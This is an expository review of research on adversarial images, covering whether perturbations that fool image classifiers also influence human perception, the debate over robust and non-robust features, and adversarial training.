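Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and they doubt that participants truly recognised most of the images. They add that a network can't express this distinction, because it has to pick whichever label on its list fits best.

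### Eight guessing experiments

About 200 people took part online in each experiment, and 400 in the last. In all but one experiment, the researchers told participants about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer. Each image stayed on the screen until they chose an answer.

The images came from five published sets: the two kinds of fooling image, the digits, photographs with a perturbation confined to one corner, and computer-drawn objects with a misleading surface texture, such as an orange that a network classified as a power drill. Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, and the share of images on which agreement was above chance. They gave the average rate of agreement only for the first experiment. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers later calculated it for all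 eight experiments.

| Images and choices | Participants above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterned fooling images: network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74% | 50% |
| Same images: network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 62% | 50% |
| Same images: all 48 labels | 88% | 79% | 10% | 2% |
| Same, but asked "What is this?" | 90% | 81% | 10% | 2% |
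| Static: pick one of 8 images to match a label | 81% | 100% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: 9 possible answers | 89% | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs altered in a corner: network's label or a random one | 87% | 100% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D objects: network's label or a random one | 83% | 78% | 60% | 50% |

In the first experiment, people preferred the network's label to a random one for 45 of the 48 images and tended to reject it for the other three. Zhou and Firestone write that those three come closer to the ideal of an adversarial image, because people actively disagree with the network about them.

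The "What is this?" experiment asked people to choose a label themselves rather than guess the machine's, and their agreement with the machine hardly changed. So the results don't depend on people trying to think like a machine. But these participants still had to pick from 48 labels that included the network's, and choosing the best label on a list is very different from recognising an object unprompted.

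Zhou and Firestone conclude that people and networks have "at least some meaningful degree of similarity" in the image features they use, or can use, to match a label to a picture. They also conjecture that if a perturbation is visible, transfers well and fools an accurate classifier, people will tend to judge that the image resembles the class the network assigns.

### Ninety per cent of people, ten per cent of images

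The first version of the reply by Dujmović and his co-authors was bluntly titled *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (2019). The full paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), adds new experiments and argues that the share of people who score above chance is a poor measure of how much they agree with the network.

With 48 labels and 48 images, someone choosing at random will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those with exactly one. If each random choice has a 1/48 chance of matching, about 37% of people choosing at random would get exactly one match and about 26% would get two or more, so this method would count about 45% of them (26 + 37/2) as agreeing. The actual figures in the two experiments were 88% and 90%, but none of the 335 participants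 matched the network on even half of the images.

Agreement also varied widely between images, which can't be seen from the averages. In the 48-label task, 21 of the 48 images had agreement at or below chance. A few images, such as one of a chain-link fence, recognisably depicted their class. For about three quarters of the images, the label people chose most often was not the network's. Zhou and Firestone had reported that the network's label was among people's top five for 63% of the images, compared with 10% by chance. Together, these results suggest that people could often tell roughly what sort of label the network had chosen, but not the exact label.

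The journal eLife published the reviews of *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and named Firestone as a reviewer. The longest comments are almost certainly his, since their writer uses "us" for the team that wrote the 2019 paper. He replies that the counts were meant to test the claim that the images are *totally* unrecognisable. If 95% of people on a diet lose some weight, he argues, the diet can't be totally ineffective, even if most of them lose very little.

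That defence of the counts is fair for that purpose. Dujmović and colleagues answer that Nguyen's team had claimed only that totally unrecognisable images are possible, and had noted that some of its images make sense once the viewer knows the label. They also point to stronger wording in the 2019 paper, which describes people's agreement with the machine as "surprisingly universal". Better-than-chance agreement was nearly universal, but the average agreement in that experiment was 74%, where guessing would give 50%.

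### Changing the answers on offer

The five new experiments each had about 200 participants. The first used ten of the patterned images and offered four labels for each. For half of the participants, the three alternatives to the network's label were random. For the others, the researchers picked alternatives that shared some visible feature with the image. For example, the network called a picture containing a fluorescent orange curve a volcano, and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could also involve an orange curve.

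With random alternatives, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, about twice the 25% expected by chance. With competing alternatives, the rate fell to 28.5%, which is only slightly, but still reliably, above chance. The network's confidence in its label was more than 99% with all of the competitors available.

Firestone objects that the researchers, being human, chose alternative labels that looked right to them, so other people were likely to agree. He adds that the 2019 paper never claimed people would rank the network's label first out of 1,000. Dujmović and colleagues accept that their selection carries this risk, and say they therefore don't conclude that agreement would be close to chance with all 1,000 labels. The objection limits what we can infer from the 28.5% about the average fooling image. But if people had seen something in the picture that suggested a volcano and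 not a lamp, fewer of them should have chosen a tempting alternative.

### Changing the images

Nguyen's team had made five fooling images for each class. In their second experiment, Dujmović and colleagues first asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class. They then showed those images to new participants, who chose between the network's label and random alternatives. Agreement with the network was well above chance for the most typical images and significantly below chance for the least typical. In their reply to the reviewers, they report that for "tile roof", people agreed with the network on 75% of trials for one image and about 17% for another.

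Some drop was inevitable, because the preliminary vote had sorted the images by how they looked to people. Firestone also notes that the 2019 paper had predicted a mixture of readable and unreadable images. The network's equal confidence about both sets is more telling. Whatever led it to label an image "tile roof" was also present in images where people saw no sign of a roof, so one readable image doesn't show that people and the network recognize tile roofs by the same features.

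The third experiment varied the type of image and the training set, always with ten possible answers, so chance agreement was 10%. Agreement averaged 26% on images that fooled networks trained on ImageNet photographs. On images that fooled networks trained on handwritten digits, it was 13.5% for the patterned type and 10.4% for static. People's habits may explain part of the 13.5%, since they chose 0 and 1 more often than the other digits whatever the image. The comparison between training sets also changes several things at once. The digit images have no colour, and digits have few features apart from their exact shape, so people had less to go on.

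The algorithm used to generate the images also mattered. In the fourth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made static-like images with a gradient search that started from random pixels and continued until a network was more than 99% confident of a chosen class. Participants saw three of these images next to five real photographs of the class and picked the image that matched. They performed at chance overall, and did not do reliably better on any single image. Zhou and Firestone had found above-chance agreement on all eight of their static images, but those came from the evolutionary algorithm, and on close inspection many have a small object-like patch near the centre.

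Firestone accepts the chance-level result and calls this experiment the paper's most interesting contribution. He suggests that the images may contain patterns too fine for human visual acuity. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also make mistakes when an object's colour or pose changes, which people can easily see, and that a single algorithm produced both readable and unreadable patterned images. Those points count against acuity as a general explanation, but they don't rule it out for static, where the signal could well lie in very fine detail.

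The reviewers also objected that if a second network failed to match these images to their labels, human failure would not be evidence of anything special about human vision. Dujmović and colleagues responded with a fifth experiment, using images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way with high confidence. But these images were made with an evolutionary algorithm, so the experiment doesn't establish how well the static-like images made with gradients transfer between networks.

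People again chose the shared label well above chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were competing labels. The second result bears most directly on transfer, but two features of the design lowered agreement. The first author removed images that he thought really looked like their class, and the competing labels came from 20 other people's suggestions for what each image resembled. People therefore had to choose between the network's label and some of the best human answers. The result with random alternatives still fits Zhou and Firestone's conjecture, which requires only some resemblance to the class.

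### How far colour and curves can go

The two groups disagree about what people based their choices on. Zhou and Firestone worried that participants might call an orange-yellow blob a "bagel" just because bagels are that colour, so their second experiment offered the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". People chose the first 62% of the time, which Zhou and Firestone took as a sign that they were using "deeper features". Dujmović and colleagues point out that a network with 99% confidence in its first choice has at most 1% in its second, so the second choice need not be the alternative people find most tempting.

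A rough calculation shows how much a superficial cue could explain. Suppose half of the patterned images contain a cue that rules out 90% of the wrong labels, and people guess among the rest. On the other images, they guess at random. When choosing between the network's label and one random alternative, they would match the network on 95% of the images with a cue and 50% of those without, or about 73% overall. The table compares this model with the measured rates and with a second model, in which people recognise the network's class in 48% of the images and guess on the others.

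| Answers offered | Cue model | Recognition model | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label and one random label | 73% | 74% | 74% |
| Network's label and three random labels | 55% | 61% | 50% |
| Network's label and three competitors that share the cue | 25% | 61% | 28.5% |
| All 48 labels | 11% | 49% | 10% |

The cue model fits much better, but it is only an illustration, because other combinations of cue strength and frequency would fit as well and the four-label figures come from ten images. Firestone observes that people answered the 48-label question too quickly to have read every label, which would reduce agreement under either model. That doesn't explain the low agreement with four labels, which people could easily read. So, apart from a few images that clearly depict their class, most of the agreement probably comes from cues that many classes share.

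### Does a shared colour count as a shared feature?

If an orange curve makes both a person and a network more likely to choose "volcano", both are using an image property loosely connected with volcanoes, and in that sense they overlap. Zhou and Firestone's conclusion requires only this overlap, so the reanalysis doesn't overturn it. Dujmović and colleagues themselves say that superficial features play some part in human recognition.

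But neither paper establishes that the network was responding to the cue that people used. A participant may choose "volcano" because of the curve's colour while the network responds to a fine texture along its edge. Researchers could test this by turning the curve blue and checking whether both people and the network choose "volcano" less often. If only the people do, their original answers matched the network's by coincidence, because the two were using different cues.

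Even if people and the network relied on the same cue, they would use it very differently. An orange curve leaves several classes open for a person, but the network classifies the same image with near certainty as one of 1,000 classes. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, suggests that part of this difference comes from the task. A person free to speak might describe one fooling image as grey and white bars on a swirling background, whereas a network can output only a label such as "crossword puzzle". Its confidence would then mean that this label fits better than the others on the list, not that the picture shows a crossword.

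He argues that a fair comparison should put people under the same constraint as the network, much as psychologists avoid judging what infants know with tasks that need good motor control. That constraint explains why a network gives an absurd label instead of none, but not why it rates "volcano" far above "table lamp" when people, given the same four labels, are nearly indifferent.

The guessing experiments are therefore only indirect evidence on whether perturbations mislead human vision. They make it less surprising that the 2018 and 2023 perturbations could influence people's choices, since people can pick up weak cues to a network's class when they have a reason to look for them. They also make it more plausible that people in the 2018 and 2023 experiments chose an answer that fit a cue without seeing the wrong object.

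### Adversarial images in the brain scanner

A button press can't show whether someone saw a bagel or merely chose the word. Recordings from the visual cortex might help, because they show how the brain responds to an image before the person answers. *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2021) reports brain scans of three people, including the first author. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

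The participants saw 40 ordinary photographs, 40 perturbed versions that the network AlexNet misclassified, and 40 noise-like fooling images. AlexNet gave each fooling image the same label as one of the photographs. To people, the perturbed photographs looked almost like the originals and the fooling images looked meaningless.

For each set of 40 images, the researchers measured how differently each pair activated a given brain area, giving 780 differences. They correlated the differences for the ordinary photographs with those for each of the other sets. The correlation is high if the area responds about as differently to a perturbed dog and a perturbed car as it does to the originals, and the same holds for the other pairs.

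In all three people and all five areas of the visual cortex examined, brain activity for the perturbed photographs resembled activity for the originals more than activity for the fooling images did. The similarity between fooling images and photographs was significant in only 4 of 15 tests. Brain activity therefore matched what people reported seeing rather than AlexNet's labels.

Surprisingly, in the first six of AlexNet's eight layers, the perturbed photographs were also closer to the originals than the fooling images were. The seventh layer showed no reliable difference, and the order reversed only in the output layer, where AlexNet turns its internal activity into a label. Zhang and colleagues stress the mismatch between AlexNet's inner layers and its answers, and see it as a sharp contrast with the brain. But on this measure, most of AlexNet's layers showed the same ordering as the visual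 cortex.

A second analysis used AlexNet's activity to predict the brain's responses. Models fitted to the ordinary photographs also worked for the perturbed ones in 113 of 120 cases, but they failed in 111 of 120 cases for the fooling images, which are unlike any photograph. This fits the chance-level guessing on gradient-made static, since Zhang and colleagues also made their fooling images with a gradient search.

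The scans are much weaker evidence about whether a perturbation can slightly shift human perception. A perturbed photograph has nearly the same pixels as its original, so any system that responds to pixels should respond similarly to both. If an altered dog shifted the brain's response slightly towards "bird", as the small biases in the 2018 and 2023 experiments might suggest, the overall correlation could stay high. The perturbations also came from an attack on a single network, and participants saw each image for two seconds.

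*Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used a shorter presentation of 300 milliseconds, which was still almost five times as long as in most sessions of the 2018 experiment and allowed time for feedback between brain areas. It compared brain responses to adversarial images made with and without full access to the network, in regions from the early visual cortex to the fusiform gyrus, which helps to recognise objects and faces. Each condition had its own scanning run, so a small difference between conditions could partly reflect changes in attention or in the scanner between runs.

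A later paper, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), approaches the problem by using existing fMRI data to model brain areas that respond strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. Most of its analyses use perturbations too faint for people to notice, and it describes the effect of such targeted noise on actual brain responses as unknown.

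## Whether perturbations carry features that people use

A perturbation computed from a gradient usually looks like noise, so it is odd that it pushes people towards a particular answer. It would be less odd if the noise contained patterns that correlate with the target class, as Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They think perturbations fool networks by changing patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs but that people can't make sense of.

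### Useful, robust and non-robust features

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They scale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if its value tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

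where E is the average over all images. A useful feature is robust if it still goes with the label after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second.

Suppose furriness averages +0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for lorries, so that y · f(x) averages 0.5. If the permitted perturbations can shift furriness by at most 0.2, the average stays at 0.3 or above and the feature is robust. A faint pattern across the whole picture might be just as useful, but tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up and might shift it by 0.8. Its average would then fall to −0.3, and it would point to the wrong class. Standard training rewards a feature only for being useful, so it doesn't favour furriness over the faint pattern.

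These definitions don't refer to people. A brittle feature can still be visible, although Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features brittle "and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, notes that planes usually appear against a blue background, so an attack towards "plane" may well make a picture of a dog bluer. People can see a blue tint, even though a small change to every pixel can add or remove it.

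Nakkiran also considers the definition vacuous, because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that has the same value on every real photograph. For example, one can add a term that is zero on photographs and enormous on images very close to them. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition doesn't quite capture what they mean, and say their experiments support a stronger claim than the definition can express.

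### Learning from labels that look wrong

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The team perturbed each training photograph until a standard network assigned it to a chosen class, then changed its label to that class. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled. The team then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on clean photographs with correct labels. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new one would have learned nothing useful from them.

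In one version, the team chose the new class at random for each photograph. In the other, the original class determined the new one, so every bird, for example, was assigned the class "cat". The table gives the new networks' accuracy on clean photographs. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10.

| Images and labels used for training | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
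| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class, labelled as that class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class, labelled as that class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The perturbations were small. According to Nakkiran, their Euclidean size on CIFAR-10 was 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image, each value changes by about 2.3 levels on a 0-to-255 scale.

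The version with fixed classes is the stricter test, because a network could fit those training labels by learning that anything that looks like a bird is a "cat". A network that learned only this would get every clean photograph wrong, so the one that reached 43.7% accuracy must have learned a good deal from the perturbations.

With random classes, a network could also succeed by learning from faint traces of robust features in the perturbations, as Goh (2019) suspected in *Robust Feature Leakage*. If a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker shifts it by 0.1, a dog perturbed towards "cat" scores −0.9 and still looks like a dog. But if the labels are random, the images labelled "cat" will score slightly higher on average than those labelled "dog", and a network can learn from the difference. Goh trained a simple classifier on the random-class images using only robust features,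 and it got 23.5% of clean photographs right. With fixed classes it got 6.8%, which is below chance, as expected if the robust features point to the wrong answer. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy in the fixed version.

Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that Goh and Nakkiran were both sceptical at first but independently reproduced the effect. The size of the effect depends on the attack. When Nakkiran used fixed classes and an ε of 8, the new network gave the correct label to 23.7% of clean photographs and the shifted label, such as "cat" for a bird, to 40.4%. It had therefore learned more from the visible content of the pictures than from the perturbations. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team say that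 their networks relied more on the perturbations.

In experiments from the same discussion, Eric Wallace trained networks on another network's mistakes, or on its labels for unrelated images. These networks also did better than chance on real test photographs. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that if the first network links green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and the second network will learn the same link from that wrong label. This explanation seems right, but people can see green grass. So when a network learns successfully from wrong labels, the images must contain useful information about the new classes, but people may be able to see that information too.

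### Why perturbations transfer

If non-robust features are properties of the photographs and not of one network, separately trained networks will tend to learn similar ones. A perturbation that reverses such a feature in one network should then reverse it in the others. To test this explanation of transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-class images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations, though this is only a correlation across five designs.

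Nakkiran provided a better test by making perturbations designed not to transfer. Each step of the attack moved the image towards the target class for one network and towards the correct class for ten others. With an ε of 8, these perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network of the same design only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary perturbations of the same size fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-class experiment with the non-transferring perturbations, the resulting network classified only 2.5% of clean photographs correctly.

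So some adversarial examples are bugs, meaning they depend on one network's quirks. Such bugs can appear even when the data have no brittle features. Nakkiran trained a network to tell all-black from all-white images, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule would resist perturbations 90 times larger than those that fooled the trained network, which had curved its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also think the results support their explanation of transfer, because the new network learned almost nothing from the perturbations that didn't transfer.

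The human experiments used nearly the opposite of Nakkiran's method, since attacking an ensemble favours features its members share. His perturbations would be a good control in these experiments. They have the same ε and fool the attacked network just as well, but if people respond only to shared features, their choices should stay at 50%.

### Shortcuts and overlapping features

Later work questions whether non-robust features should count as features of the images at all. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made images with mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then trained networks on them in several ways. Some networks learned from class labels, as in the 2019 experiments, while others learned without labels, for instance by restoring images that the researchers had covered with noise.

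For photographs in 200 classes, training with labels on the non-robust images gave about 65% of the accuracy that ordinary images give, while training by removing noise gave only 14%. For the robust images, the figures were 88% and 86%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training. Both kinds of feature came from networks trained with labels, so their origin alone doesn't explain why only the robust ones remained useful when the training method changed. People learn a great deal about what things look like without being told their names, so on this account they would have little reason to pick up the shortcuts.

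Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, put the cause inside the network. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. If an attacker raises the activity of feature i by δᵢ, and its direction overlaps with that of the target feature by oᵢ, the target rises by

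δ₁o₁ + δ₂o₂ + … + δₘoₘ.

If a perturbation raises 200 features by 0.1 each, and each feature overlaps with the target by 0.05, then each contributes only 0.005 to the target, but together they contribute 1. The 200 features may be unrelated to the target in meaning, which would explain why perturbations look like noise.

In small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that those with more superposition were more vulnerable to attack, and that training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. In a realistic image network, they could test only whether this training reduced superposition, and only with an indirect measure. They suggest that a new network can learn from the relabelled images because the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features.

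If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a perturbation towards "dog" may contain nothing that looks like a dog. It would push people towards "dog" only if the features in human vision happened to overlap in ways similar to the network's, or if the perturbation also contained something doglike. Gorton and Lewis's mechanism therefore gives little reason to expect a bias in people, but finding one wouldn't refute them, because they don't claim that superposition is the only cause.

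### What the theory predicts for people

Perturbations can bias people towards a class. In the false condition of the 2018 study, people chose the targeted class more than half the time, and in the 2023 study, their choices between two altered images of an omelette changed with the question. People must therefore have some sensitivity to non-robust features, or perturbations must also change something else, or both.

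The assumption that perturbations change only non-robust features looks especially doubtful given Goh's results. An attack can change a robust feature slightly without reversing it. Such a small change can't make an omelette look like a cat, but it might affect which of two versions of the same omelette people choose, because the paired task cancels out everything else. This would also explain why networks respond much more strongly than people. Networks would respond to both the small change and the reversed non-robust features, while people would respond mainly to the small change.

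Alternatively, people may use non-robust features, but only weakly. Veerabadran and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues, who argue that the human visual pathway may filter out the signal in adversarial perturbations. An imperfect filter would leave a small bias. Veerabadran and colleagues also cite brain scans by Han and colleagues, in which the early visual cortex represented adversarial perturbations differently from random noise. The signal therefore seems to reach at least the early visual cortex, though the scans don't show that it influences what people see.

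The human experiments can't separate these explanations, because they used perturbations that could contain both kinds of feature. A new experiment could use perturbations towards "cat" that fool ordinary networks but don't change the answers of networks trained to resist attacks. If people still chose the version perturbed towards "cat", they would probably be using features that count as non-robust. If the bias disappeared, the nudge would be the better explanation.

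Either way, the human results don't refute the 2019 theory, because it is about why networks fail. But they are evidence against the idea that any perturbation that fools a network must be meaningless to people.

### From shared errors to shared features

The case that people and neural networks share features depends on three premises: perturbations bias people towards the class that the attack targeted, damage to the picture doesn't explain the bias, and sensitivity to the same image structure explains it better than the alternatives do.

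Critics of the premise about bias can point out that the faintest perturbations swayed people far less than they swayed a network. One reply uses Firestone's distinction between performance, which is what a system does in a particular task, and competence, which is what it can do. People's answers to the paired question in 2023 showed a sensitivity that doesn't appear when they simply name a picture, so a difference in behaviour can exaggerate the difference in what people and networks can detect.

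But the distinction also creates a problem for the argument, because people and networks can give similar answers even when their abilities differ. A person pressing the button that matches a network's answer therefore doesn't prove that both use the same feature. The reply also leaves open how specific the bias is, since the evidence for similar classes, such as cat and dog, comes only from the conspicuous perturbations used in 2018.

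Perturbations may damage the picture, and there is now direct evidence of how they can do so. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 270 networks with the same photographs and averaged the perturbations for each photograph. The averages often showed the outline of the photographed object with light and dark reversed. Adding such a pattern to the photograph lowers the contrast of the parts that identify the object. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect, and it closely resembles the obfuscation that might explain the extra errors found in 2018. However, it occurs mostly in untargeted attacks, and the human experiments used targeted ones.

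Masking can't easily explain the results for images that contain neither of the two classes, and the 2023 experiment rules out a general loss of image quality because it varied the question people were asked. Subtler damage could still affect people's choices. For example, the perturbation towards "truck" might smooth an image of an omelette while the one towards "cat" roughens it, and people might associate smoothness with trucks and roughness with cats. Their choices would then change with the question. But people and networks would then both be linking roughness with cats, so even under this explanation they would share a feature, though a very crude one.

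The premise about shared structure is the hardest to establish. In the guessing experiments with fooling images, people and networks could have reached the same label through different cues. This is less likely with gradient-based perturbations, because they change each pixel in the direction meant to raise the ensemble's probability for the target. Any catlike features that people see in the perturbation are therefore present because they also raised the networks' probability for "cat".

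However, "more likely" may mean only very slightly more likely. Each step of the 2018 attack changed every pixel value by the same amount, even if that value barely affected the networks' answers. So people might respond to a visible part of the perturbation that contributes almost nothing to those answers.

To find out whether perturbations carry features that people use, researchers would have to divide a perturbation into parts and test each part on both people and networks. Menn and colleagues did this for networks. Their four test networks classified 82% of the clean photographs correctly. Perturbations with an ε of about 5 reduced that to 32–37% when confined to the object, and to 61–69% when confined to the background. So the part of the perturbation that lies on the object, where its outline can appear, causes most of the drop in accuracy. These were untargeted attacks, and the team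 didn't measure how each part influenced people's choices.

### Would any imperfect viewer be vulnerable?

People might be vulnerable to adversarial examples even if they don't use the same features as neural networks. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, Ford and colleagues (2019) claim that any classifier with many inputs, human or machine, will have adversarial examples if it makes some mistakes on more ordinary distortions such as random noise. People make such mistakes, so their vulnerability may be inevitable.

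A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. If random noise with a standard deviation of σ per pixel value makes a viewer misclassify a picture 1% of the time, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, then the boundary is only 2.33σ from the clean picture. The noise moves a picture with 196,608 pixel values by about σ√196,608, or 443σ, so a perturbation in exactly the right direction could reach the boundary while being about 190 times smaller than the noise. Real boundaries may be curved, and people's mistakes vary from one look to the next, so this figure is only an illustration.

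But even if the argument is sound, it shows only that some small perturbation would mislead a given person, not that one computed on a network would. In a space with that many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/443. A perturbation towards the network's nearest error would therefore barely move the image towards the person's, unless the two directions were related. Veerabadran and colleagues likewise note that people and networks needn't be vulnerable to the same examples. Ford's claim makes human adversarial examples less surprising, but it doesn't explain why perturbations would transfer from networks to people.

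### Edges, textures and higher-order statistics

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both "exquisitely sensitive to subtle, higher-order statistics of natural images". Higher-order statistics describe relations among many pixels, such as how short edges line up to form a long contour. Simpler statistics include average brightness and the correlation between the brightness of neighbouring pixels.

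The team argues mainly by elimination. Since perturbations from both convolutional and self-attention networks influenced people, the common factor is more likely to be the photographs than the network architecture. The mirrored control also supports this argument, because people preferred the aligned perturbation even though the mirrored one had many of the same statistics. However, the team didn't vary a particular higher-order statistic while holding the simpler ones constant. Their conclusion is reasonable, but so broad that almost any shared visual pattern would fit it.

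An explanation based on edges and textures is more a specific form of this one than a rival to it. The 2023 preference for perturbations with more edges is only weak support, since it may be unrelated to the target class. A stronger test could rearrange a perturbation to keep the correlations between pairs of pixels but remove the continuous edges. Rough texture would be enough to explain people's bias if the bias survived this change, while the arrangement of the edges would matter if it vanished.

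The averaged perturbations of Menn and colleagues suggest that traces of whole objects may be hidden under the noise in each network's perturbations. Twelve people looked at each averaged perturbation on its own, with its contrast raised, and chose among 20 classes. They picked the class of the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. The team didn't test people on perturbations from a single network. A separate network did no better than chance on those, but it identified 56% of the averaged ones made with the same attack.

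This is strong evidence that perturbations can contain features people recognise. But people recognised the object in the photograph, not the wrong class that an attack had targeted. Explaining a bias towards "cat" requires the generation effect, Menn and colleagues' term for a targeted attack adding features of another class. They report that this is common in targeted attacks, but the 80.7% figure doesn't measure it.

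The 2018 attack in effect averages the gradients of its ten networks, because it uses the gradient of their averaged log-odds. If the noise in each network's gradient is independent, averaging ten networks reduces it by a factor of about 3, and averaging 270 reduces it by a factor of about 16. The 2018 perturbations should then be somewhat more readable than those from one network and much less readable than Menn's, which is consistent with a real but weak influence on people. However, networks of similar design probably share some of their noise, and averaging would not remove the shared part.

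A more accurate network won't necessarily produce perturbations closer to what people use. Standard training rewards any useful feature, so a network might become more accurate by learning more of the features that people ignore. The title of *Adversarial alignment* (2023) refers to a trade-off between the strength of an attack and its relevance to human perception, which suggests that the two don't necessarily improve together. In the 2023 comparison of network types, people clearly preferred the perturbations from one of two almost equally accurate ensembles, which is also evidence against accuracy being the deciding factor.

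### Real features and artefacts

A pattern that both people and networks respond to might still not be a property of the objects in the picture. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that patterns can be artefacts as well as signal or noise. Artefacts come from the process of recording or analysing the data, but they can still be useful for prediction. For example, a viewer can use a lens flare to tell where the light in a scene came from, even though the flare's shape depends partly on the lens and the flare was not an object in front of the camera.

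His mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. A sum of smooth waves that approximates a signal with a sudden jump overshoots the signal next to the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is, although it gives the wrong value for the signal there. A network's layers might produce similar by-products that help it classify photographs without matching anything in the scene.

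Buckner thinks a pattern that people can't see may still be real. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people, and those contrasts may matter to other birds. A pattern that people do see may also be an artefact of human vision, so their agreement with a network doesn't prove that the pattern belongs to the object.

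He suggests triangulating, as sociologists do when they study the same question using several methods with different weaknesses. A pattern that appears with every method is less likely to be a by-product of one. Agreement between two networks trained on ImageNet is weak evidence by this standard, because they share their photographs and much of their training. People did not learn to see from ImageNet, so their agreement with the networks is stronger evidence. The human experiments therefore give some reason to think that part of what a transferable perturbation changes is not just an artefact of the networks, but people responded only slightly, so it is unclear how large that part is.

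## Networks trained to resist perturbations and their effect on people

The perturbations in the 2018 and 2023 experiments came from networks with no special protection against attack, and they changed people's answers by a few percentage points. Perturbations computed on robust networks have a much larger effect. When Gaziv and colleagues used a robust network to alter pictures towards a chosen class, people picked that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perhaps robust networks are better at finding weak spots in human vision, or their perturbations may simply add a visible likeness of an animal from the chosen class.

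### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to make its loss L small on average over the training photographs. The loss is small when the network gives the correct class y a high probability. Adversarial training requires the loss to stay small even after an attacker has chosen the most damaging perturbation δ for each photograph x:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

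The inner maximum is an untargeted attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, the software attacks a batch of photographs, adjusts the weights so that the network gives the attacked versions their original labels, and then attacks the next batch using the adjusted network. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten attack steps per image, and estimate that each round of training therefore takes about nine times as much computation.

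This training protects networks only partly. Their best network classified 93.7% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but only 73.7% after attacks with an ε of 8. It was also less accurate on clean photographs than the best ordinary networks, which get nearly 100% right.

### Why these perturbations look like something

A classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results shows what this training does. Suppose that pixel value i is on average μᵢ above a midpoint for dogs and μᵢ below it for cats, where μᵢ can be negative. If the weight wᵢ has the same sign as μᵢ, the pixel adds |wᵢ| × |μᵢ| to the average score for the correct class. An attacker who can change every value by ε takes away |wᵢ| × ε. What remains is

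Σ |wᵢ| × (|μᵢ| − ε).

Wherever |μᵢ| is smaller than ε, giving the pixel any weight lowers the score, so its best weight is zero. With an ε of 8, the classifier still uses a patch around the ears where |μᵢ| is 20, but it ignores a faint pattern across the whole picture where |μᵢ| is 2, even though thousands of such pixels together might have been very useful to an ordinary classifier. An attack on this classifier changes only pixels with nonzero weight, so the perturbation now falls on the ears.

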